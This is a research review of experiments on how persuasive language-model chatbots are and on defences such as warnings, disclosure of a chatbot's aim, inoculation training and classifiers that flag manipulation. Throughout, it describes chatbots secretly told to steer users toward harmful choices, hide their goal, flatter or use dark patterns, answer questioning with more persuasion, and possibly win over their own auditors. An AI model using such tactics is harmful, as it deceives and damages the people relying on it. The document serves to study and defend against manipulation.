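A filter that only removed false claims might do little to reduce the persuasive effect. When every setting was chosen to maximize persuasion, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points and counted about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. In these experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion. If that relationship is causal and applies equally to false claims, deleting the six or seven false ones would remove about 2 points and leave nearly 14. Listeners would be better informed, but a one-sided selection of accurate facts could still change their views substantially.

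### Is the effect still growing?

Comparing each gain with its starting point gives the growth factor *g* from the simple model of boosting. The starting points for the first two rows come from the accepted manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Change to the persuader | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) | Growth (*g*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times the computing power | 10.6 | 1.6 | 1.15 |
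| A hundred times the computing power | 10.6 | 3.2 | 1.30 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 | 1.41 |
| Every lever at its most persuasive setting | 9.4 | 6.5 | 1.69 |

All four values are below 1.9. Above that level, people would shift more than they originally did, even with a boost that removes 48 percent of the effect. If such a boost worked in these conversations, it would reduce the strongest persuader's 15.9 points to 8.3, slightly less than an average persuader achieved without it. Doubling the effect through size alone would take almost seven tenfold increases in computing power, if the trend continued that far. Post-training is less predictable. It accounted for a 41 percent increase between two versions of one model that OpenAI released less than eight months apart.

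The effect of model size also depends on the format. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* that further increases in size added less and less to the persuasiveness of single written messages. They found a steadier gain in conversations, perhaps because a model can answer objections and keep supplying information.

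Published results for the newest models don't show whether the effect is still growing. The 2026 experiments, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, found an average effect of about 13 points, compared with 10.6 points for fact-based arguments in 2025. But the later conversations were longer, the debaters had picked issues on which they expected to be persuasive, and the comparison groups differed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) also warns against comparing scores from systems that interact with people to different degrees. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the 2026 attitude experiments, which is consistent with continued growth but could also reflect how its developer trained it.

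The evidence so far suggests that AI becomes gradually more persuasive as models get larger, with occasional jumps from training. No experiment has found an upper limit, though the researchers note that some theories of communication predict one.

### Hidden aims and familiar tactics

Most of this research involved persuaders that argued openly for a political position. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested assistants with hidden aims. They gave 233 people imaginary problems about money or relationships, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One group discussed the problems with a neutral assistant, and a second group with one secretly instructed to promote a harmful option. A third group's assistant had the same secret aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

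In the money problems, about 60 percent of choices shifted towards a harmful option with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant, 28 percent in its results and 36 percent in its summary. In the relationship problems, the rates were about 42 percent for each manipulative assistant and 13 percent for the neutral one.

Giving the manipulative assistant a list of tactics had no clear effect on how often people shifted to a harmful option, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the money problems, 29 percent of people whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive unprompted, compared with 13 percent of those whose assistant did not. Still, 76 to 87 percent of participants described the manipulative assistants as helpful, depending on the assistant and the type of problem.

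This is a problem for boosts that teach people to recognise manipulation tactics. Sabour and colleagues' plainer assistant did as much damage as the one that used a list of such tactics, and Hackenburg and colleagues' most effective persuaders relied on facts. The retired woman's course might help her recognise the false deadline, but not an assistant that calmly recommends the wrong savings plan. Asking who pays the assistant might protect her better. The evidence is limited because Sabour and colleagues' study was small and the losses were imaginary.

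### Voters

People are harder to persuade on questions they have already decided. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with an AI that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by around 2 to 3 points. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where voters presumably had weaker opinions, the effect was more than 10 points.

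The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about four times the effect of traditional video advertisements, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. The pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points according to 404 Media, but by 2.3 according to Czarnek, a co-author quoted by Polskie Radio. Lin and colleagues also found effects around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

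The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. This knowledge did not prevent the effect, though it may have reduced it. A more specific warning did help in an experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). Telling people that the model was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28 percent.

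### How long the effect lasts

Much of the effect fades within weeks. After a month, about a third of it remained in Lin and colleagues' experiments, and 36 to 42 percent remained in the 2025 experiments on British political issues. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their listeners to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. They also offered people from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus and found no remaining effect on how much those people donated.

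This decay limits how much one conversation can change public opinion. It matters less when someone acts immediately, for example by signing a contract, because the contract remains in force after the effect fades. A persuader could also return before the effect faded, but none of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase it.

### From experiments to everyday life

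The participants were mostly paid volunteers who had agreed to talk about politics with a stranger. People who would refuse such a conversation may react differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that earlier experiments focused on public policy and used mainly British and American participants. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* cautions that a model's persuasiveness depends on how people use it.

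None of these experiments has studied a relationship that lasts for months, and it isn't obvious which way that would change the results. A human friend or family doctor might out-persuade an AI that easily beats strangers, but people might also develop a kind of trust in a companion chatbot that can't form in a 14-minute conversation. The experiments also can't show what a system far more capable than today's would do, because the measured trend covers only existing models and a new method of persuasion might not follow it.

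Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news at the University of Oxford, has argued that influencing people in the real world is much harder than many warnings assume. In a 2023 article with Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, he argued that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown because misleading content was already plentiful, and its influence was limited by how much of it people wanted and how much reached them.

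The later experiments mostly don't answer that objection, since their participants were paid to take part. Outside an experiment, as Vargiu and Nai point out, people can ignore a chatbot and hear many competing messages. For example, a chatbot that moved each person it talked to by 10 points but reached only 2 percent of voters would shift average opinion by 0.2 points. An advertisement that moved people by 1 point and reached half of voters would shift it by 0.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for influencing a large population.

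There are good replies to Simon, though. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a persuader built into a popular assistant wouldn't need to find an audience. Average opinion is also the wrong measure for fraud or a bad sale, where the harm falls on the person in the conversation. The retired woman is already talking to the sales chatbot, so it can harm her however many other people ignore it. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system with harmful aims could persuade its auditors. They would have to read what it wrote as part of their job.

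## Experiments on strengthening people's own judgment

Most listeners in the persuasion experiments had no preparation for what they would hear. Researchers have since tested several ways to prepare listeners, and a single paragraph of text produced one of the largest effects so far.

### A warning before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The paper is a September preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Participants gave their view on a political question, talked to a chatbot that tried to change it, and answered again. Some of them first read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one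 side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 contested questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. People who had read the warning moved 1.8 points less than the others in the first experiment and 3.2 points less in the second. The second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the results as percentages, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut belief change by 48 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 37 to 60 percent.

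The true reduction in persuasion could be larger. The chatbot always argued against participants' initial view unless they started near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them, and the experiments would have counted that drift as belief change. A warning presumably doesn't prevent this drift. However, the reduction was only 2.1 points when the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages.

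A third group in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue. They moved 3.5 points less than people without a warning, close to the 3.2 points for the general warning. So people may not need to know a particular persuader's aim, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from knowing it. If so, a general warning could help the retired woman with the savings chatbot without anyone having to inspect the chatbot's instructions.

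General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could be chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against persuasion specifically. But this is weak evidence of discernment, because every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade, so the warning was always appropriate. If the warning also makes people discount a neutral assistant by half, they lose good advice, and neither experiment could have detected that. The political questions also had reasonable arguments on both sides, so people had no correct answer to hold on to.

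### Whether a warning is a boost

A boost is supposed to give people a skill that lasts after the intervention ends. Participants read this warning just before the conversation and answered questions just after it, so the experiments don't show whether any effect lasted.

In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) say boosting aims to give users "simple, reusable strategies". Most of their strategies are rules for what to do and when, such as consulting an independent source before acting on a chatbot's advice about anything with real consequences, or asking the chatbot for the strongest counterargument. Orchinik and Rand's warning instead gives readers a fact about language models and leaves them to work out what to do with it.

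However, someone who remembers the general warning that any chatbot may have instructions to persuade can apply it to the next chatbot she uses. A notice that a particular chatbot will argue for the death penalty helps only with that chatbot, and it has to come from someone who knows the chatbot's instructions. The general warning is therefore closer to a boost, and "short-term boost" seems the fairest description until someone tests people a week later.

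If the effect does not last, something has to display the warning before every conversation, and people may stop reading it, as they did with cookie notices.

### Naming the author and naming the aim

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Most of the evidence suggests that knowing this doesn't make people harder to persuade.

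Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the difference in effect between the AI label and no label was only 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way.

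Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still shift their views towards its conclusion. Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views shifted.

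Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of disclosure in live conversations. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that presented itself as campaign outreach and argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label before and during the chat identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuading with facts and evidence, and the order to conceal its goal.

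| Disclosure | Shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The simplest explanation is that people knew they were talking to an AI even without the label. Between 98 and 99 percent of participants in every group said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5 percent of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. People knew less about the chatbot's aim. Everyone had a hint of it from the campaign framing, but stating it explicitly still halved the effect.

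Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels also fail because AI messages tend to rely on logic and evidence, which readers may find credible whoever wrote them. This can't be the full explanation, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot also relied on facts but lost half its effect once people knew its purpose.

Knowing a persuader's aim may therefore help where training in spotting tricks does not. A listener who knows that her source has been told to argue one side has a reason to discount its selection of facts, even if she can't find an error in any of them. An advocate's case is weaker evidence than a neutral summary of the same length, so people who give it less weight are judging well.

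Disclosure can also weaken honest persuasion. A health authority that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might also see its effect halved, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants judged the campaign's methods less acceptable after reading the instructions. Disclosure also relies on the deployer being honest. The company selling the ten-year savings plan is unlikely to announce that it told its chatbot not to mention the exit charge. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

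### Arguing back

People who knew the chatbot's aim also said they had argued against it more, by half a point on a seven-point scale. They became no angrier, and they stayed in the conversation slightly longer. The disclosure may have worked by prompting people to think of objections, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured the arguing after the change in attitude, so they cannot tell which caused the other.

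Some evidence suggests that people argue less when they think their partner is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their views more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinion or a fixed one, so they apparently saw little point in trying to persuade it.

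This habit may be fairly easy to correct, because an objection is useful whether or not the chatbot accepts it. A boost could tell people to raise objections for their own benefit. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which conversations worked about equally well whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. The habit may depend on the topic, since people might defend a cherished theory against anyone but not bother to argue with a chatbot about exercise.

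People can also argue back against an AI and still judge badly. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Resistance was especially important among the participants most invested in a theory. Some protected their wrong beliefs by dismissing the chatbot as naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

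### Playing the part of a language model

A longer boost teaches people how language models learn to write as they do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which the user plays a model in training. She first predicts the next word in a text, then imitates example answers, and finally chooses between two acceptable replies, picking the one she thinks would earn the higher reward. A running score goes up or down with her choices. Some of the material directly concerns persuasion; for example, she produces messages that use appeals to credibility and logic to persuade someone to lose weight.

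Of the 274 Americans in the final sample, 141 used LLMimic and 133 watched a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked with one of three chatbots: a fundraiser for Save the Children, a scammer that asked for money without naming a cause, or a hotel booking assistant that promoted "featured" hotels.

The tutorial reduced the odds of giving in by 42 percent, so someone with a 50 percent chance of giving in would instead have a 37 percent chance. The evidence is weak because the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of about two thirds to almost none. Participants also knew the payments were imaginary.

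Success rates fell for all three chatbots, including the charity's. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance that doesn't distinguish legitimate from manipulative persuasion, but they see some signs of discernment in other results. Among people who agreed to pay, LLMimic users gave more to the charity than the others did ($72 versus $63) and less to the swindler ($43 versus $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the groups were so small that the differences could easily be due to chance. LLMimic users also rated the hotel assistant as more truthful, which is hard to interpret because the assistant was steering them.

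It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their own AI literacy, but neither those scores nor trust in AI explained who resisted. Perhaps LLMimic helped only by reminding people that chatbots can persuade, which Orchinik and Rand did in a single paragraph. No experiment has compared the tutorial with that paragraph.

### The inoculation record

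The largest body of research on boosting concerns inoculation, and most of it predates AI persuaders. The meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* covers 42 studies with 42,530 people. Of these, 31 measured how credible people found misinformation, but only 12 reported how well people told credible information from misinformation.

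That gap matters because a reader who rejects more false posts may simply be rejecting more posts of every kind. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists developed to study perception, separately estimates how well a person distinguishes true from false and how inclined she is to answer "false".

Studies of inoculation have produced conflicting results. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues which found that inoculation made people better at telling true from false. They also cite an earlier reanalysis of inoculation games, by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, which found that the games made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. In a third study, inoculation against emotional manipulation improved this ability only when the researchers also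 reminded people to think about accuracy. The gains can also be narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements that favoured delaying climate action. It made no difference to how well they judged true statements, or false ones that supported climate action.

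Guo and colleagues tried to teach people to tell true claims from false ones. They identified 13 groups of persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and wrote a briefing on how common each is and which tend to appear together. Participants practised on three claims and read a reminder that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false. In an experiment with 749 Americans, the gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider on a seven-point scale among people who received the briefing than among those who received none, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics and close to zero on familiar ones.

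The researchers detected no drop in people's belief in true claims, so the briefing did not seem to make them cynical. The reminder may have helped prevent this. When the researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a similar briefing without the reminder, the model rated true claims as less believable but did not lower its ratings of false ones.

The experiments that found large effects measured only resistance to persuasion, while those that measured discernment found small or uncertain gains. The comparison is rough because the warnings came before conversations, whereas Guo and colleagues' participants judged single claims. Still, a 48 percent cut in persuasion does not mean a 48 percent improvement in judgment.

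Most inoculation research uses headlines, posts or videos, which stay the same whatever the reader thinks of them. Wardle and colleagues point out that inoculation games follow a fixed decision tree, while a chatbot's next message depends on what the user has just written. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes applying inoculation to AI by letting students experience its failures first-hand, and describes the idea as untested. Komissarov argues that being told about the failures protects people less than being fooled by one. The warning experiments suggest that telling people helps, at least for the length of a conversation, but they didn't include a group that learned from experience.

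### How quickly training wears off

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people on how long inoculation lasts. In one, participants read a text defending the scientific consensus on climate change and later saw a misleading petition against it. In another, participants played Bad News, a game in which the player spreads misinformation on a simulated social network. Some participants reread the text or played a new version of the game after eight or nine days.

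The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which allows comparison between studies that used different scales. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Format | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect |

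The text kept about 38 percent of its initial effect after a month. A booster, in which people read the text a second time, seemed to restore some of the effect, but the difference between those who read it once and those who read it twice could be due to chance. The game's effect faded faster, even though the game requires more from the player. In other experiments in the series, short videos remained effective for up to a month.

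How much people remembered best predicted how long the protection lasted. Motivation to resist misinformation mattered less, and repeating the text improved memory without raising motivation. This suggests that methods teachers already use to help people remember could make the protection last longer. Testing may also serve as a reminder. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a 15-minute game was gone after two months, but lasted three months when researchers kept testing the players.

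Fading makes boosting more expensive but not impractical. A short video costs little to show, and inoculation videos in Germany have had more than 42 million views, according to Maertens and colleagues. A month's protection is worth the time it takes to read a short text. But the retired woman cannot time her refresher well, because she doesn't know when the sales chatbot will appear. Someone who relies on training needs either repeated sessions or a habit that no longer depends on remembering the lesson.

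### Checking what the chatbot claims

Checking claims would be a good habit of this kind because, unlike general suspicion, it can separate true claims from false ones. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people use a health assistant that gave them misinformation. One of its claims, according to Digital Trends, was that ginger could outperform chemotherapy. Participants who got a friendly, conversational assistant trusted it more than others trusted a flatter one.

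The researchers gave some participants a way to verify the information. Merely seeing a verification button had almost no effect. People who used it rated the information as less credible, but only half of those who had a choice used it. Suspicious people may be more likely to check, so their suspicion could explain some of the difference. The experiment also included a group that had to check, which helps separate the effect of checking from that of suspicion.

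A defence that works only for the half who use it needs another way to reach the rest. Herzog and Hertwig expected boosts to fail people who lack the motivation to adopt them, and this looks like an example. The conditions were also favourable, since the button was already on the screen. The retired woman would have to open another website and know what to search for.

People also need to check a chatbot's answers against other sources. MIT Sloan reports a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its suggestions or asked for justification, GPT-4 tended to respond with more persuasion, which the researchers called "persuasion bombing". Asking a chatbot for reasons seems like a way to check its answer, but may only prompt more persuasion.

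### The experiment that is missing

If the argument from cognitive limits is right, a given boost will protect people less as persuaders improve. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the persuader's strength while keeping the boost the same, or one that lets the persuader adapt to the boost. No published experiment on people appears to do either.

The warning experiments come close in some respects. Orchinik and Rand used two different models, and the percentage reduction did not vary detectably between studies or topics. That fits the simple model's assumption that boosting removes a constant share of the effect. But the two experiments also differed in topics and in how they measured attitudes, so they don't isolate the persuader's strength. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the persuader the same and varied the issue. They found that disclosure helped both on issues where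 people were easier to move and on those where they were harder to move.

The persuader did not adapt in either case. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the chatbot from knowing which disclosure a participant had seen, and Orchinik and Rand do not report telling their chatbot about the warning. A real persuader could have instructions for dealing with suspicious users. It might admit at the start that it works for the seller, then volunteer a minor drawback of the savings plan to seem balanced. The woman would have been right to expect a biased chatbot, but might still conclude that this one is honest.

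Guo and colleagues tested a stronger persuader against a fixed briefing, but only on simulated readers. They had a language model write 2,000 false claims, some with help from the same catalogue of strategies that the briefing taught. The most effective form of help raised average believability from 2.68 to 2.94 on a seven-point scale. Briefing the simulated readers lowered the rating of these improved claims to 0.32 points below that of unassisted claims shown to unbriefed readers.

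This is encouraging but is only weak evidence about people. The full briefing improved discernment by 1.29 points in GPT-4o-mini playing simulated Americans and by only 0.23 points in human participants. Fan and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch. Their swindling chatbot persuaded 32 percent of the people who had not used LLMimic, whereas OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57 percent when a model played the victim. The stronger attacker was also handicapped because it used the typical patterns of misinformation that the briefed readers had learned to recognise. An attacker trying to get past the briefing would avoid them.

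The missing experiment matters partly because existing results don't show whether a boost removes a share of the persuasive effect or a fixed number of points. Suppose a boost removes 48 percent of a 10-point effect, or 4.8 points, and the persuader then becomes twice as strong. If the boost still removes 48 percent, as the simple model assumes, people move 10.4 points. If it still removes only 4.8 points, they move 15.2.

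Researchers could already test how well a written warning protects people against weak and strong AI persuaders. They can vary a persuader's strength by changing its model, training or instructions, and the warning is a single paragraph. They could randomly assign people to a weak or a strong persuader, with or without the warning, and tell half of the persuaders what their listeners had read. They could also add a neutral assistant that gives sound advice, to see whether warned listeners still take it.

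## Experiments on machine monitors that warn the user

A written warning is the same before every conversation, but an advisory filter analyzes the conversation itself, so it could in principle flag only the sentence that is manipulative. Two experiments from 2026 tested such monitors on people talking to manipulative chatbots.

### Showing people a chatbot's tactics

In the experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Participants first rated how true they found eight statements, from 0 to 100. They then discussed the topic of one statement with the chatbot, which tried to raise their belief in that statement. They had to send at least seven messages.

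About half of them, 238 people, used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). DISARM then put a small tag under each manipulative reply. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing the user, and the hidden incentive it might serve.

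People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less. After adjustment for topic, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 16 points. As in the warning experiments, some of the remaining 3.3 points may be drift towards the middle of the scale, because participants discussed statements they had rated low. The experiment had no group with a neutral assistant to measure this drift.

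DISARM lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's ethics by 1.8 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered their intention to act on its advice by only 1.0 point. They also showed little open resistance. About 40 percent of their messages contained no pushback, and fewer than 5 percent challenged the chatbot's motives, although these figures include messages sent before the notice appeared.

The 78 percent reduction is larger than the 48 percent that written warnings achieved, but the experiments used different chatbots and topics. DISARM also includes a written warning, a notice that every user had to read. The experiment tested the whole interface at once, so nobody knows how much the tags and explanations added. Revealing the hidden incentive may have mattered most, because disclosing a campaign chatbot's aim halved the chatbot's effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Testing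 a group that saw only the notice would show whether machine monitoring of the conversation is worthwhile.

The experiment also can't show whether DISARM made people more discerning or just more resistant to chatbots, because every participant talked to the manipulative one. One result suggests that suspicion spread to AI assistants in general. Agreement that they have their users' best interests in mind fell by 0.4 points among people with DISARM and by less than 0.1 among the others. But the researchers measured this after telling everybody about the hidden goal, and three other measures of trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

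### Detecting manipulation from the text

Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan with at most one tactic and one hidden incentive. DISARM's interface took its labels from that plan instead of detecting the tactics itself. The researchers chose this design to test disclosure without the errors a detector would add. Their result estimates what an advisory filter could achieve if it had access to the persuader's intentions. The retired woman's filter would have that access only if the finance company handed over its chatbot's private plans.

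The researchers had also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled replies too. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means two raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), two researchers each read 150 chatbot messages and judged 47 manipulative. If each had picked 47 at random, they would still have agreed on about 57 percent of the messages, mostly by both calling them harmless. They actually agreed on 90.7 percent, which is 33.7 points above chance out of a possible 43 and gives a kappa of 0.78.

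The two DISARM annotators' chance-corrected agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49, and the model's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11. If chance agreement was also 57 percent, the annotators agreed on 72 to 78 percent of the labels, and the model agreed with them on 57 to 62 percent, which is hardly better than guessing.

The difference between the two studies probably reflects how obvious the manipulation was. Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave their chatbot blunt instructions, such as to claim a personal memory in the first person. DISARM's chatbot chose from 17 tactics. The researchers had made it subtler after pilot participants spotted the manipulation unaided and lost interest in the tags. Detection may therefore work best on manipulation that people can most easily spot themselves.

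Detection accuracy also depends on the persuasion technique. *Proactive Defense* tested several language models on artificial texts containing 23 techniques. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's alerts that are correct with the share of cases it catches. The models detected appeals to authority, fear and patriotism fairly easily. Several scored below 0.20 on red herrings, which distract from the issue, and on attacks on someone's reputation. GPT-4 scored above 0.90 on appeals to fear but only 0.45 on straw man arguments, which misrepresent an opponent's position.

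Small changes to the instructions made a large difference. Adding a description of each technique raised Llama 3 8B's score on whataboutism (answering criticism by pointing to someone else's faults) from 0.11 to 0.70, but cut Gemma 2 27B's score on false dilemmas from 1.00 to 0.53. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. But developers need correct labels to train and test a detector, and using a better model doesn't settle which label is correct when careful human readers disagree.

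A detector could highlight the sales chatbot's false deadline, and two annotators might disagree over its question about the grandchildren. But the chatbot left out the exit charge, so there is no phrase to highlight. To detect the omission, a filter would have to have data on what savings plans usually cost or look up this one.

### Alerts from a working classifier

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a monitor that had to detect manipulation on its own. They had 150 Americans use a chatbot based on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation about social media. At ten fixed points, the chatbot used a "dark pattern", a design that steers people against their own interests. It flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed human experiences, introduced a topic the user had not raised or encouraged something harmful. After each one, the participant made a choice, such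 as whether to accept the chatbot's suggestion.

A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, checked every exchange for dark patterns. When it flagged one, an animated dog beside the chat barked, and the interface displayed the name of the suspected pattern and a question for the user about the exchange.

The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. Two groups were briefed on the five patterns before they started, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups received live alerts, which one group could dismiss and the other had to answer in writing. All participants could flag messages they thought were manipulative.

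| Protection | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer | Manipulative messages that participants flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live alerts, dismissable | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live alerts, written reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the group with dismissable alerts followed the chatbot's steering significantly less often than the unprotected group. The difference was clearest when participants chose between two real Paris hotels and the chatbot warmly described the one with lower ratings and a higher price. Half of the unprotected participants chose that hotel, compared with 13 percent of those with dismissable alerts.

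This experiment compares a boost (the briefing) with a filter (the alerts). People who got dismissable alerts did about 6 points better than those who got the briefing alone, but that could easily be chance. Given the spread of scores within each group, the alerts could be anywhere from about 4 points worse to 17 points better. Reliably detecting a true difference of 6 points would take roughly 160 people per group. The briefing groups also did not differ significantly from the unprotected group, though the differences came close to significance.

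Conditions favoured both defences. The briefing covered exactly the five patterns that participants were about to meet, and the classifier's instructions closely matched the chatbot's. To favour a brand, for instance, the chatbot had to describe one option in two or three warm sentences and the other in a single plain one, and the classifier was told to look for several sentences about one option and one about the other. A real manipulator would not share its instructions with the filter.

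The researchers had expected alerts that required a written reply to work best, since making people respond before they continue has reduced overreliance on AI in some one-off decisions. In this experiment, requiring a reply had no clear benefit. The researchers suggest that writing one may use up attention people need for examining the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. The experiment also doesn't show that requiring a reply did any harm, because that group did not differ significantly from the group with dismissable alerts.

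### Protected judgment or a second steer?

The dismissable alerts changed people's choices but did not measurably change what they noticed. Across the experiment, 80 percent of participants flagged no manipulative messages. When participants were asked afterwards to rate how present dark patterns had been on a seven-point scale, those with dismissable alerts averaged 3.1 and the unprotected group averaged 3.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

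Flagging is a poor measure of recognition in this group, because people have little reason to flag a message that their monitor has just warned them about. The ratings are better evidence. People who understood a series of alerts about dark patterns would probably report more dark patterns than people who saw no alerts, but this group did not. With 30 people per group, however, the experiment could have missed a modest increase.

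An alert might have prompted people to check the hotels' ratings and prices, which were available through links, and decide on that basis. The monitor would then have protected their judgment, even if they could not name the tactic later. Or they might have taken the alert as a signal to reject whatever the chatbot had just suggested. In that case the monitor steered them too, and the outcome was good only because the monitor was right. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge this concern, describing such a monitor as "a second layer of persuasion operating on the first" and calling for independent audits of it.

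The hotel result fits both explanations, since anyone who rejected one of the two hotels had to pick the other. The other choices don't distinguish between the explanations either. In eight of the ten, participants accepted or declined a suggestion, and declining counted as resistance whether or not the suggestion was sensible. For example, the chatbot flattered the user's taste and then suggested something. Someone who declined every suggestion would have had a perfect score, so the drop from 71.7 to 53.7 percent may reflect resistance rather than discernment.

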